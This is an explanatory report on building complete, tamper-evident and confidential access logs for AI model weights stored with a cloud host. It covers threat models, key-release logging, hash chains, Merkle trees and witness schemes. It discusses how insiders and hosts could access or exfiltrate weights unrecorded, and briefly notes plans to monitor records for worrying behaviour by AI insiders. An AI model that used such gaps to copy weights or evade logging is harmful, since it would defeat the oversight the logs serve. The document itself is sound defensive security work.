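# Private and Verifiable Access Logs for AI Model Weights on an Untrusted Cloud

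## Why a lab would hide its access records from its own cloud host

An access log for AI model weights records who used a trained model's files, when, and with whose permission. The weights are the learned numbers that make up the model, and anyone who copies them can run it. AI companies, usually called labs, often keep these files on another company's machines. That company, the host, handles the weights, the requests for them and quite possibly the log. The lab wants a log that has no gaps and that nobody can falsify undetected. It may also want the host to learn nothing from the log. These goals are hard to meet together because the easiest way to log a storage service is to let the storage company write the log.

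### Weights, checkpoints and rented storage

Weights are expensive to make but cheap to use. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American nonprofit research organisation RAND, gives reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It puts the cost of running a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is about three quarters of a word). Someone who steals the weights avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) notes that weights can also reveal some of the algorithmic innovations behind them. It adds that a company can isolate weights as discrete files on secured servers, which it cannot do with the know-how in its researchers' heads. This isolation makes it feasible to log access to the weights.

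A checkpoint is a saved version of a model's weights. A lab saves many during training and keeps the ones it may want to test, improve or release. A checkpoint's size is the number of parameters times the bytes per parameter, so one trillion parameters at 2 bytes each take 2 terabytes (TB). Compressed to 4 bits per parameter, the same model takes 0.5 TB, and RAND warns that such compressed versions still perform decently.

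The files usually sit in object storage, a service that keeps each file under a name and delivers it on request. The Atlantic Council's *Securing cloud infrastructure for AI* (2026) lists model weights among what such storage holds, and notes that cloud providers also supply the services that check identities and collect logs. A lab typically splits a large checkpoint into pieces, which many servers fetch at once, decrypt and load into the AI chips' memory. At a combined 10 GB a second, a 2 TB checkpoint takes 200 seconds to arrive.

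A hypothetical lab keeps twelve checkpoints of 1 to 4 TB, 24 TB in all, on one cloud host. Forty people and services at three sites may use them, and together they make 5,000 accesses a day, or about one every 17 seconds. An access is any single use that needs permission: a full load, a read of one piece, a copy, or the release of a decryption key. Most are small, since 5,000 full loads of 2 TB would move 10,000 TB a day. Each access leaves a 1 KB access record of who used which checkpoint, when, by what means and under whose authority.

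In this invented case, the log grows by 5 MB a day, or 1.8 GB a year, which is about 1/13,000 the size of the weights. A technique that multiplies traffic tenfold therefore adds very little traffic when the lab applies it to the log, but a great deal when applied to the checkpoints.

### What the host sees

Encryption hides a file's contents, but the host can still read several facts about every request because it has to deliver the right bytes to the right machine and bill for them. The inferences in the right-hand column are illustrations, not documented cases.

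| Visible to the host | In the example | What the host might infer |
|---|---|---|
| Account | The product team's account reads checkpoint 9 for the first time | A research model is on its way into a product |
| Network address | Requests for checkpoint 9 start to come from the site where the lab's safety testers work | Testing before release has begun |
| Object name | The same file name recurs every day while eleven others go quiet | The lab has settled on one candidate |
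| Time | Reads continue through a weekend | A deadline, or an emergency |
| Volume | Two hundred servers each fetch the same 3 TB within an hour | A launch is close, and the model has about 1.5 trillion parameters |

A lab can replace revealing file names with random strings, but this gives only limited protection. The host can still link repeated accesses to the same file because the string stays the same, and it can recognise a checkpoint of unusual size under any name.

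Whether a cloud host would look at a lab's access records depends on its incentives, which are mixed. In its October 2026 filing for a stock-market listing, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, described its cloud providers as "investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors". It cautioned that they have "visibility into our pricing and commercial terms", according to the Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*. Anthropic has also committed to spend at least $114.5 billion with Google through 2033 and $110 billion with Amazon through 2036, whether or not it uses the capacity, so it cannot easily leave a host that sees too much. The warning is about prices and contracts, but it takes only a small inference to extend it to storage traffic, because Google builds its own Gemini models and would gain from knowing when a rival's next model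 is due.

The commercial motive for hiding access records has limits. A host that resells a lab's model has to prepare for the launch, so it normally knows the date. Some hosts also have rights to the models. Mondaq's *Where Dependence Sits* (2026) explains that Microsoft has access to OpenAI's intellectual property until 2032, though some research-related categories drop out earlier, and that Amazon has no comparable rights over Anthropic's. Hiding the use of a model achieves little if the host may lawfully use it too. Secrecy is more useful for unreleased checkpoints and internal experiments, including failed ones.

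A second motive holds even when the host is friendly, because an intruder may be inside its systems. RAND lists suppliers among the routes to stolen weights. One of its examples is the Storm-0558 attack on Microsoft's Outlook, in which attackers obtained a cryptographic key, used it to forge login tokens and entered the accounts of dozens of organisations. A readable access log would show such an intruder which accounts reach the weights, when those accounts are idle and which copies of the weights are real. RAND suggests planting fake copies as decoys, though it adds that many experts think decoys are ineffective. An intruder who could read the log could easily identify a decoy that nobody ever reads.

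### Why keep records at all

A lab that kept no log would have no log to hide. It would also have little chance of noticing a theft or reconstructing one. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked beyond recall. Size works in the defender's favour here, since moving terabytes takes time and produces conspicuous traffic. (The same size makes ordinary use conspicuous to the host.)

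Insiders are a harder problem, because their access is legitimate. The experts whom RAND interviewed generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that the filing mentions people who take a job under a false identity and employees who share data under outside pressure. When someone with valid credentials misuses a checkpoint, the access record may be the only trace. RAND also wants employees to know that the lab monitors their use of the weights, as a deterrent. RAND recommends the insider-threat guide from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, which CISA updated in 2026. ExecutiveGov's *CISA Issues Updated Insider Threat Mitigation Guide* lists controlling and tracking access among the features of an effective programme.

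The lab also has to keep its access records for years. According to RAND, most skilled, persistent intruders stay in a system for years before anyone discovers them, so an investigator in 2028 may need to know who accessed a checkpoint in 2026. Two years of the example log come to 3.65 million records and 3.65 GB, which is easy to store. It is harder to show after two years that the records are the original ones and that none are missing.

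Outside auditors have the same need and less reason to trust the lab. RAND has also examined how the nuclear, chemical and health-care sectors enforce security standards, to inform similar regimes for frontier AI. An auditor under such a regime would want records that the lab could not have rewritten just before the inspection.

### What the RAND security levels ask of a log

The 2024 report sorts its recommendations into five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each tied to the attackers a system should withstand. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call the same levels WSL1 to WSL5.

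| Level | Attackers | What RAND asks of access records |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Log which account accessed the weights, and when |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Record all sensitive interactions, including those with code that can reach the weights, in a store that allows writing but no editing |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Review samples by hand, flag anomalies automatically, and record every authorised full copy |
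| SL4 | Leading state-sponsored groups in their standard operations | Make the monitoring logs uneditable in hardware, and match all communications to a small set of known uses |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | The measures above, with the weights on a completely isolated network except for production use |

At SL3, RAND also caps the number of people with each kind of access: 100 may run their own code on the weights under strict output limits, 50 may work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and 20 may make copies. Some experts wanted a total in the low tens, while others saw no need to cut access so sharply. The example's forty users would fit under the cap of 50. Cloud storage is still acceptable at this level if the lab uses machines that it shares with no other customer and a network dedicated to sensitive data.

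One way to make a log uneditable in hardware is to use a data diode, which passes data in one direction only, into a separate network. RAND suspects that standard cloud services cannot isolate the weights as strictly as SL4 requires, though a "boutique" service might. In 2024 it called SL5 "currently not possible". RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) has since proposed SL5 facilities that operators can build today, with proven technologies, to run trained models, and the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) covers that level.

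RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026), published on 25 August, is the most detailed treatment of a single level. It proposes 262 controls against 31 highly feasible lines of attack, for a lab to put in place step by step within six to twelve months. RAND adapted the controls from NIST SP 800-53, the US government's general catalogue of security controls. myctrl.tools' *NIST SP 800-53 Revision 5* counts 69 controls in the catalogue's Audit and Accountability family, including controls on which events to log, what each record contains and storage capacity for logs. Under the catalogue, a record should establish the type of event, its time, place, source and outcome, and the identities involved, which is close to the 1 KB record in the example. RAND's summary doesn't break down the 262 controls by family, so it doesn't show which logging controls RAND kept.

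The log measures in the 2024 benchmarks cover who may write, edit and review logs, and none involves hiding them from the cloud company. The NIST catalogue comes closer, with a control that protects audit information from unauthorised access, modification and deletion. But a host that runs a customer's logging service under contract would ordinarily count as authorised.

### Three adversaries

*The curious host* follows the protocol. It stores what the lab sends, returns it unaltered and keeps the service running. But it also records and analyses everything it sees. The curious party may be the host's commercial department, a single employee with access to the storage logs, or a government agency that has served the host with an order.

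*The tampering host* reads the data too, but also alters or withholds it. It might delete a record, return last week's log as if it were today's, or show the lab one version and an auditor another, which is called a split view. One plausible motive is to hide a breach of its own. The Atlantic Council notes that cloud providers do not comprehensively disclose flaws in their services when customers don't need to act. A lab therefore cannot count on its host to report what went wrong, though staying silent about a flaw is far less serious than forging a customer's log. Cryptography cannot stop a host from switching off its machines, so the realistic aim is for the lab to notice when data has changed or disappeared.

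*The dishonest insider* works for the lab and has valid access rights, like any of the forty users in the example. This person wants to use a checkpoint without leaving a record, erase the record afterwards, or make it name a colleague. Encryption against the host doesn't stop the insider, who may hold the keys. The insider could also work with someone at the host, with one deleting the lab's copy of a record and the other deleting the host's, so a design that stops either of them alone may fail when they cooperate.

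### The cryptographic tools

*Encryption* scrambles data with a secret key so that only someone with the key can read it. It does not hide how large the data is, when it moves or where it goes.

A *cryptographic hash* is a function that turns data of any length into a short fingerprint, commonly 32 bytes. Anyone with the data can recompute the fingerprint, and nobody can feasibly find different data that produces the same one. A lab that keeps the 32-byte fingerprint of a 2 TB checkpoint on its own premises can therefore check that the host has returned the checkpoint unaltered.

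A *digital signature* is a value that the signer computes from a message with a private key and that anyone can check with the matching public key. It shows which key signed the message and that the message has not changed since, but it does not show whether a set of messages is complete. If the host deletes one of the day's 5,000 signed records, the other 4,999 still pass every check. In a table of controls for model weights, RAND recommends hashes and signatures for verifying the weights themselves, but a log also needs a way to tie its records together.

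An *enclave* is a hardware-isolated environment whose memory even the machine's owner should be unable to read. *Attestation* is a hardware-signed statement of which software an enclave is running.

### Four properties, and why ordinary cloud logs lack them

A log that serves the lab against all three adversaries needs four properties:

- *Completeness:* no access can happen without leaving a record.
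- *Tamper evidence:* the lab or an auditor can detect any change, deletion or reordering of records.
- *Confidentiality:* the host cannot read the records.
- *Traffic privacy:* the host cannot infer accesses from the traffic it sees, whether that traffic consists of reads of the weights or uploads to the log.

A host's log of its own storage is fairly complete, because every request passes through the host's servers and the host can record any file that an insider at the lab fetches. But the log covers only the storage service. Once a server has loaded and decrypted a checkpoint, a copy from that server to another machine may not appear in the log. The log is also only partly tamper-evident. Some hosts sign their log files, which exposes later edits by a customer but not edits by the host, since the host holds the signing key. The log provides no confidentiality or traffic privacy from the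 host, because the host writes it.

The lab could instead write its own records, encrypt them and upload them to the host. It would gain confidentiality but lose some completeness, because the log would depend on the lab's own software, which an insider may find a way to bypass. Traffic privacy would hardly improve. If the lab uploads each record right after the access it describes, the host can count the day's 5,000 accesses and time each one without reading the records. The host also still sees the reads of the weights, as it would without any log. The lab has to disguise both the uploads and the reads, which differ enormously in size.

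Hiding access records from the host also has a security drawback. RAND observes that organisations get a variety of protections simply by using modern cloud platforms, but a host that cannot tell one access from another cannot warn the lab about an unusual one. A lab that hides its access records therefore has to do that monitoring itself.

No published system appears to combine the four properties for model weights. Research on secure storage, logging and confidential computing covers them separately, and applying that work to weights requires extrapolation at several points. Completeness has to come first, because sealing and hiding a log is useless if an insider can access the weights without being logged.

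## Making every access to the weights leave a record

Whether a log is complete depends on what counts as an access. An *access* occurs whenever a person or machine that cannot currently read some of a checkpoint's weights becomes able to read them, by receiving either the decrypted weights or a key to them. This definition covers loads, reads, copies and key releases. Receiving a key counts because the lab should assume that anyone with the key can get the encrypted file from the host.

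### Five hard cases

| Event | Access? | Visible in the host's storage log? | Visible in a log of key releases? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone downloads an encrypted checkpoint but has no key | No | Yes | No |
| A serving cluster loads a checkpoint onto 200 machines | Yes, 200 of them | Yes | Yes, if each machine requests the key itself |
| A user queries a model that is already in memory | No | No | No |
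| Someone copies a decrypted file to another machine | Yes | Only if the copy passes through the host's storage service | No |
| An engineer restores an encrypted backup | Not until someone obtains the key | Yes | Only the later key request |

Downloading the encrypted file is harmless by itself, but the lab still has a reason to record it, since a thief could take the file now and steal the key later. If one machine in the cluster obtained the key and passed it to the other 199, the log would show one access instead of 200.

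Queries to a model belong in a separate log from accesses to its weights. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how a few contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a credential for sending requests to a model. They used it to run Anthropic's Mythos Preview outside their assigned work. Nobody took any weights, so a log of weight accesses would have shown nothing unusual. Repeated queries can still help someone build an imitation of a model. *C8s* (Asad, McClurg and Andrade, 2026), a design for running sensitive software on rented machines, leaves that problem to the application.

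Restoring a backup of the key server is more serious than restoring a backup of the weights. The restored server could release keys without adding anything to the live log, so the lab should treat the restoration as an access to every checkpoint whose key the server holds.

The definition of access covers only reading, but a policy framework from Anthropic (2026) counts both unauthorised exfiltration and malicious modification of weights as critical safety incidents. Overwriting a checkpoint without reading it is therefore not an access, but the lab can detect the change by comparing the checkpoint against a hash kept on its own premises.

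### Recording at storage or at key release

A lab can record accesses where the files are stored or where the keys are held. The cloud provider controls any record made at the storage service. In *SecLaaS* (2013), a logging design for cloud investigations, the provider extracts entries from its own systems, encrypts some fields for investigators, links each entry to the previous one with a hash, and signs a daily proof. These measures protect entries after the provider has written them, but they cannot reveal an event that the provider never recorded.

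The alternative is to store only encrypted weights with the host and keep the keys elsewhere, on a server that the lab controls. The lab then records accesses at *key release*, when the server gives a decryption key to a person or machine. The server first sends the access record to the log, and releases the key only after the log confirms that it has stored the record.

*Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi et al., 2026) calls a similar rule "commit before disclosure". Its system, CORDE, protects users' data rather than weights. It keeps a user's prompts inside an enclave and lets information out only after a separate ledger has stored the exact contents, the recipient and the reason. The ledger also holds the keys to saved conversations and releases them only to approved software that writes to the same ledger. Otherwise the operator could decrypt a conversation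 on a second machine that writes to a different ledger. On a benchmark in which an AI agent often calls outside services, keeping these records added 0.44% to the time per task.

Under this rule, a serving cluster that restarts while the log is down cannot load its model, so a lab would need several copies of both the log and the key server.

### Keypad: a log entry before every key

The idea of tying keys to records is older than today's AI models. Geambasu, John and colleagues, in *Keypad* (2011), built a file system for laptops and USB sticks that people might lose. Their concern was that encryption fails silently: if a thief finds the password on a note, the owner never learns which files the thief opened. Keypad works as follows:

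1. Keypad encrypts each file with its own random data key. It then encrypts the data key with a second key, which only a remote server holds, and stores the result in the file's header with a random 192-bit identifier.
2. When a program opens the file, Keypad sends the identifier to the key server.
3. The server writes the identifier and the time to its log before it answers.
4. The server returns the second key, which Keypad uses to recover the data key and decrypt the file.
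5. Keypad erases the key after a set lifetime. If the program still needs the file, Keypad requests the key again, which adds another record.

A separate server stores the file names. The owner can choose different companies to run the two servers, so that one company sees accesses to meaningless identifiers and the other sees names but no accesses. Keypad also prevents a thief from disguising a record with a false name. When the owner renames a file, Keypad encrypts the data key using a scheme tied to the new name, and the key can be decrypted only after the name server has registered that name.

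Contacting a server for every read would be slow, so Keypad keeps keys in memory for a while. Geambasu and colleagues tested this by compiling the Apache web server, a job with 75,744 reads and writes. With a key lifetime of 100 seconds, only 486 of those operations had to contact the key server. The job took 112 seconds on an encrypted file system without auditing. On a local network, Keypad added 2.8% to that time when it fetched keys for neighbouring files in advance. Keypad was much slower on a simulated mobile connection with a 300-millisecond round trip, where the job took 79.4 minutes with a one-second key lifetime and 9.2 minutes with a 100-second lifetime. Further optimisations reduced the time to 2.7 times the duration without auditing.

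After a theft, the owner takes the last time the device was certainly in safe hands, subtracts the key lifetime, and treats every file with a record after that point as exposed. If a file has no record after that point, the owner can conclude that the thief did not read it. Subtracting the key lifetime accounts for keys that were still in memory, which a thief could have extracted. In a twelve-day trial, memory held an average of 38 keys at any instant. A record shows that the server released a key, but not whether anyone read the file or what they did with it. Keypad may fetch keys that nobody uses, and in three simulated thefts these made up 3 of the 30 keys in the log, 6 of 67, and 0 of 12.

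The guarantee given by Geambasu and colleagues depends on trusting the device until it is lost, and it excludes malware that runs while the owner still has the device. A lab cannot assume the same, because the authorised user may be the thief. The narrower guarantee that still holds is that someone who starts with only the encrypted file cannot read it without creating a record.

### Carrying the idea over to weights

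Key release adds proportionally less delay for weights than for office files, because a lab loads a few very large files while a laptop opens thousands of small ones. If a checkpoint takes 200 seconds to transfer, a key request that takes 0.3 seconds over a slow connection adds 0.15%.

Decryption is the main overhead. *CryptoTensors* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) extends Safetensors, a widely used file format for weights, to hold encrypted models. It encrypts each tensor (an array of numbers, such as a single weight matrix) with its own random key, encrypts all those keys with one master key, and stores the encrypted keys in the file's header. The header also contains a policy on who may load the model, and a digital signature protects it against changes.

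To open the file, the loading software checks the signature and the part of the policy that applies on the local machine. It then sends the header and some facts about the machine to a key broker, a server that holds the master key. The broker checks the signature and its own part of the policy before it returns the key. Only the broker's check protects against a dishonest insider, who can alter the software on a machine they control.

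The added keys take up little space, about 178 KB for a model with 32 billion parameters and 707 tensors. Loading takes much longer, though:

| Model size (parameters) | Loading software | Unencrypted | Encrypted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | Transformers | 4.6 s | 25.6 s |
| 8 billion | vLLM | 1.7 s | 27.1 s |
| 32 billion | Transformers | 21.2 s | 107.7 s |
| 32 billion | vLLM | 7.6 s | 111.9 s |

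Once loaded, the models generated text at nearly the same speed as before. If loading time grows in proportion to size, a single machine would take about an hour to load a 2 TB checkpoint in vLLM, instead of four minutes. But most of the delay comes from the prototype, not the cryptography. A 300 MiB tensor took 0.41 seconds to load. Decryption took only 0.055 seconds of that, and copying data in memory and converting it for Python took almost all the rest. At the speed of decryption alone, 2 TB would take about six minutes, and several machines could share the work.

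CryptoTensors controls access to the weights, but Zhu and colleagues describe no log of key requests. They assume the key broker is trustworthy and leave its protection outside their design. The format also lets the loading software read the master key from a local file, which would bypass the broker. To get an access log from CryptoTensors, a lab would have to forbid local keys and make the broker store a record before it answers each key request. This combination is an extrapolation from Keypad, and Zhu and colleagues did not test it.

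Each request would also produce only one record for the whole file, because although every tensor has its own key, the master key opens them all. That is probably enough to investigate a theft. A lab that wanted a record for each piece of the file would need to give each piece a separate key on the server, as Keypad does with files. Anyone who downloads the encrypted file, including the host, can also see its size and much of the model's architecture, because the header leaves the names and shapes of the tensors readable.

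Asad and colleagues come closer to what a lab needs on rented machines. They recommend that the owner of the weights run its own key service, examine every request and be able to refuse it. The requesting machine must first prove which software it is running. The service then encrypts the weights' key so that only that machine can read it, and the cloud host passes on the encrypted key without being able to read it. The owner could therefore log every release, although the requester is approved software, not a named person.

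### Where accesses can still escape the log

The case for logging at key release depends on four assumptions, none of which is automatically true: every access needs a new key, decrypted weights stay on the machine that received the key, the name in the record belongs to the person responsible, and the key server writes the record.

**Cached keys.** A machine that keeps a key can read the file again without creating a new record. CryptoTensors also keeps each decrypted tensor in memory after its first use, and a serving cluster may hold a model for weeks. The usual solution is to make keys expire quickly. If the software has to renew its key, the log shows how long each machine held the weights as well as when it loaded them. For 200 machines, renewal every 100 seconds, as in Keypad, would produce 172,800 records a day, about 35 times the example lab's entire log. Hourly renewal would add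 4,800 records a day, roughly doubling the log.

Short key lifetimes work only if the software erases the key. An insider who has altered the software can keep the key indefinitely. The lab can then re-encrypt the checkpoint under new keys, but an insider who also kept a copy of the old file can still decrypt it, and only their first access will be recorded.

**Decrypted copies.** Once the weights are readable, copying them requires no key. Keypad doesn't cover this case either, since Geambasu and colleagues exclude decrypted data in a program's memory. The same gap exists before a checkpoint is first encrypted, because the machines that trained it held readable weights. A lab could begin each checkpoint's log with a list of those machines and the people who controlled them, but it would have to compile the list by other means.

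The lab needs to control the network as well as the keys. In a 2025 report on its ASL-3 protections, Anthropic describes limits on how fast data can leave the environments that hold its weights. At a hypothetical limit of 10 MB a second, a 2 TB checkpoint would take 56 hours to leave, which gives the lab time to notice. A copy compressed to 0.5 TB would take 14 hours. These limits do not record access or restrict copying between machines inside the same environment.

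**Shared accounts.** Many requests come from automated services. If forty people can start jobs through one service account, the log may name only that account, so it can't distinguish an insider from the other thirty-nine users. The service should pass on the identity of the person who started the job, and preferably of their device too, so that a stolen password alone is not enough to impersonate them.

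Requiring a second person's approval makes the record more informative. According to the same report, an Anthropic employee who needs access to weights must use a physical security key, give a justification and get a second person's authorisation at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically. If the key server checked for this approval, each record could contain both names, the reason and the end time. An insider trying to use a checkpoint under a colleague's name would then need the colleague's security key and an approver who noticed nothing wrong.

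People cannot approve every access individually, though, because 5,000 approvals a day at one minute each would take 83 hours. It is more practical for two people to approve a job for a limited time, and for each machine in the job to cite that approval when it requests a key. The approvers then have less information to judge by, since they see the job's purpose but not what it later does with the weights.

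Approval also fails if the two people collude. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard did not claim to stop insiders who have access to systems that process weights, or who can request it. A key server would normally let these insiders in, so the record matters most for them. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, as updated in October 2026, sets a target of January 2027 for comprehensive, centralised records of the company's critical AI development work. The company also plans to have AI search these records for worrying behaviour by insiders, both human and AI.

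**A corrupt key server.** Whoever controls the key server can release a key without recording it. Geambasu and colleagues assume this doesn't happen, but for a lab it is a serious possibility, because the server's administrators are insiders too, and an intruder who takes over the server gains access to every checkpoint at once.

One safeguard is to let outsiders check the server's software. In *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (2025), clients accept an encryption key only with proof that a public log lists the software of the server that produced it. A stronger safeguard is to split the decryption key between several servers, called trustees, so that none of them can release it alone. *Automatic verification of transparency protocols (extended version)* (Cheval, Moreira and Ryan, 2023) analyses such a scheme, called transparent decryption. To decrypt a file,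 a user first enters the request in a log, then sends each trustee one proof that the log contains the request and another that entries have only been added to the log since the trustee last saw it. A trustee uses its share of the key only if both proofs are correct.

Cheval and colleagues verified the scheme with ProVerif, a program that checks security protocols automatically. The guarantee applies to a person who encrypts a secret and can read the log and confirm its proofs. If anyone else learns the secret, the log contains the request to decrypt it. This assumes that the trustees follow the rules, but it does not require an honest log operator.

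For model weights, the trustees would decrypt only a 32-byte master key, so their work would not depend on the size of the checkpoint. A lab could give one share to its security team, one to a separate department and one to an outside auditor, and require any two of them to release the key. A single corrupt trustee could not release it alone, and work could continue if one trustee failed. However, two corrupt trustees could still release a key without a record. Splitting the key also does not restrict the machine that receives it, which gets the whole key and can keep it.

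The trustees also need reliable evidence that nobody has removed earlier requests from the log. If the log is unavailable or its proofs fail, Cheval and colleagues advise data owners to assume that someone has decrypted their data.

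## Detecting altered, missing or conflicting records

When the trustees check the log for removed requests, they rely on *tamper evidence*, which is weaker than tamper prevention. Schneier and Kelsey pointed out in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (1998) that cryptography can only reveal a deletion afterwards, and that preventing one takes hardware that cannot erase, such as a write-once disc or a paper printout.

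A tamper-evident log can still be incomplete. If an insider loads a checkpoint without creating a record, the log stays consistent and passes every check described below.

### Hash chains

A *hash chain* links each record to the one before it. If Dⱼ is record number j and H is a cryptographic hash, the log stores this value beside the record:

Yⱼ = H(Yⱼ₋₁, Dⱼ)

Suppose a log has five records, and an insider replaces their own name in record 3 with a colleague's. Y₃ changes, and so do Y₄ and Y₅, because each value depends on the previous one. An auditor who kept the original 32-byte Y₅ can recompute the chain and see that the final value no longer matches. The auditor would also find a mismatch if the insider deleted record 3 or swapped it with record 4.

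The auditor needs its separate copy of Y₅ to detect a change to record 3. Anyone who can rewrite that record can also recompute every later value, so a reader without an independent copy would find nothing wrong.

### Keys that change after every record

Schneier and Kelsey considered a machine that keeps an honest log until an intruder takes it over. Their method protects the records from before the break-in:

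1. The logging machine and a trusted machine elsewhere share a secret key, A₀.
2. For each record, the logging machine extends the hash chain. It then uses the current key to compute a message authentication code, a checksum that nobody can produce without the key, over the newest value in the chain.
3. The machine hashes the current key to get the next one, and erases the old key.

Because a hash cannot be run backwards, an intruder who arrives after record 1,000 finds the key for record 1,001 but cannot recover the earlier keys or use them to forge earlier records. The intruder can still delete those records, but the trusted machine can compute every key from A₀ and will notice the gap when it next receives the log. The scheme does not stop the intruder from writing false records from the break-in onwards.

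A lab could use the key server as the logging machine and keep the trusted machine at another site. Schneier and Kelsey note that a machine with a constant, reliable connection to the trusted machine doesn't need their method, because it can send each record immediately. The method is therefore most useful during outages, or when the lab sends records in batches.

An outside auditor gains less from this scheme, since anyone at the lab who holds the initial key A₀ can forge the whole log. Schneier and Kelsey suggest a partial remedy in which several machines record one another's latest chain values in their own logs. If the example lab's three sites did this, an insider who wanted to rewrite one site's history would also have to alter the logs at the other two.

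### Merkle trees

Hash chains are also slow to check. To prove that an old record belongs to the current chain, the log's keeper has to supply a hash for every record since. Crosby and Wallach, in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, solved this in 2009 with a version of the *Merkle tree*, which hashes records in pairs, then hashes the pairs in pairs, until a single hash, the root, remains. A tree for seven records looks like this:

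```
                     root
                /            \
          h1234                h567
         /     \              /    \
      h12       h34        h56      h7
     /   \     /   \      /   \     |
    h1   h2   h3   h4    h5   h6    |
    |    |    |    |     |    |     |
    1    2    3    4     5    6     7
```

Here h4 is the hash of record 4, and h34 is the hash of h3 and h4 together. Certificate Transparency, a public system for logging the certificates that identify websites, uses nearly the same tree. Its current specification, *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, adds one prefix before hashing a record and a different one before hashing a pair of hashes, so that nobody can pass off a pair of hashes as a record.

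An *inclusion proof* shows that the tree contains a given record. For record 4, the proof consists of h3, h12 and h567. An auditor who has the record and a trusted copy of the root takes four steps:

1. Hash record 4 to get h4.
2. Hash h3 and h4 to get h34.
3. Hash h12 and h34 to get h1234.
4. Hash h1234 and h567, and compare the result with the root.

A *consistency proof* shows that a newer tree contains everything in an older one, in the same order. Suppose the auditor saved the root when the log had three records, so the root was the hash of h12 and h3. The proof consists of h3, h4, h12 and h567. The auditor first hashes h12 and h3 to reproduce the old root, then combines all four hashes to reproduce the new one. If someone had altered record 2 in the meantime, no single value of h12 could produce both roots.

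The example lab makes 5,000 accesses a day, or 1,825,000 a year. A year's log therefore holds between 2²⁰ and 2²¹ records, so an inclusion proof needs at most 21 hashes of 32 bytes, or 672 bytes. By Laurie and colleagues' formula, a consistency proof needs at most one more hash. With a hash chain, the proof for a randomly chosen record would average about 29 MB. In Crosby and Wallach's comparison for a log of 80 million events, their prototype returned a 3 KB proof, while a hash chain might need 800 MB. The prototype processed 1,750 events a second on one processor core, so it could handle the lab's daily log in about three seconds.

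These proofs are useful only if someone asks for them. Crosby and Wallach stress that a log keeper who knows nobody will check a record can tamper with it undetected. They assume that at least one auditor is honest. They also require whoever submits a record to send the resulting root to auditors immediately, so that the submitter cannot later help the log keeper remove the record. This would protect a lab against an insider working with someone at the host.

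### Rollback and split views

To produce a *signed tree head*, the keeper of the log signs each new root together with the number of records and, usually, the time. If the host keeps the log, two attacks are possible even when the signature is valid.

In a *rollback*, the host presents an old log and its tree head as current. Every hash and signature is still correct. A reader who has saved a newer tree head will detect the rollback, but a new auditor or a server restored from a backup may not.

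In a *split view*, the lab's version of the log might include a suspicious access that the auditor's version omits. Each version stays consistent as it grows, so neither reader finds an error alone. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that a log can defeat their auditing this way, and conclude that users have to treat each log as a trusted third party unless they have further protection.

Public logs already help to prevent a similar deception with AI models. *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern et al., 2025) proposes that publishers sign their models and record the signing data in Sigstore, a public log for software. A user can then check that a downloaded model is the same version everyone else receives. Such a log shows who signed a model but doesn't record who used it.

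### Comparing tree heads

The simplest defence is for the lab and the auditor to compare tree heads over a channel that the host does not control. If two heads have the same number of records but different roots, the host's signatures on them prove that it cheated. If the numbers differ, they can ask the host for a consistency proof, which it cannot produce for conflicting logs.

Readers who seldom talk to each other can rely on *witnesses*, outside parties that check each new tree head. According to Transparency.dev, a project that develops tools for public logs, a witness signs a new head only after verifying that it is consistent with the heads the witness has already signed. Readers then reject any head without enough witness signatures. The witnesses need only hashes and the number of records, so they don't learn what the records contain.

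The readers have to choose overlapping groups of witnesses. According to a message on the mailing list for Sigsum, a public log of signatures, a log can show two different trees if its readers trust entirely separate groups. If every reader requires signatures from three of the same five witnesses, two readers may share only one witness, and the defence fails if that witness is dishonest. If they require four of five, any two readers share at least three, so the defence still works with two dishonest witnesses.

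Even honest witnesses may not prevent a slower form of rollback. Sigsum (2021) describes a log that keeps one reader on an old tree head or delivers newer ones very slowly. Every head is genuine, so the reader has no evidence of misconduct but may never see the record they need. If each head carries a timestamp that the witnesses also check, an auditor who expects a new head every hour can refuse one from last week.

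A lab could use witnesses without handing its log to a public service. A draft at the IETF (2026), the body that develops internet standards, lets an operator keep its log locally and send only signed tree heads to outside witnesses. These witnesses could include the lab's auditor and the trustees, who already check consistency before they release a key.

The key server also needs a rule for what counts as confirmation that the log has stored a record. In Certificate Transparency, a log can return a signed promise to include an entry, and browsers can accept that promise. The cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda notes that users of newer public logs follow a stricter rule and check an inclusion proof. For weights, the stricter rule seems worth the wait. If witnesses took five seconds to sign a new head, the delay would add 2.5% to a 200-second transfer.

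### Ghostor: one published hash for a whole store

Witnesses are unnecessary if everyone can read the same tree head in a public place. *Ghostor* (Hu, Kumar and Popa, 2020) applies this idea to a storage service whose users can detect both rollbacks and split views. The paper cites a proof that users who are not reliably online cannot detect split views without some trust in the server. Ghostor avoids that trust by publishing hashes on a blockchain, a public ledger that many independent computers maintain.

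Ghostor provides *verifiable linearizability*. Linearizability means that once a write has finished, every later read returns that version or a newer one, while writes that overlap in time may take effect in either order. It is verifiable because users can detect a violation at the end of each epoch, a fixed interval:

1. For every read or write, the user's software signs a short summary of the operation. The server links it to the previous summary for the same object, signs it and adds it to the object's history.
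2. At the end of the epoch, the server builds a Merkle tree from the latest summary of every object and publishes the root on the blockchain.
3. The user's software downloads the histories of the objects it used. It checks that they contain the user's own operations and match the published root.

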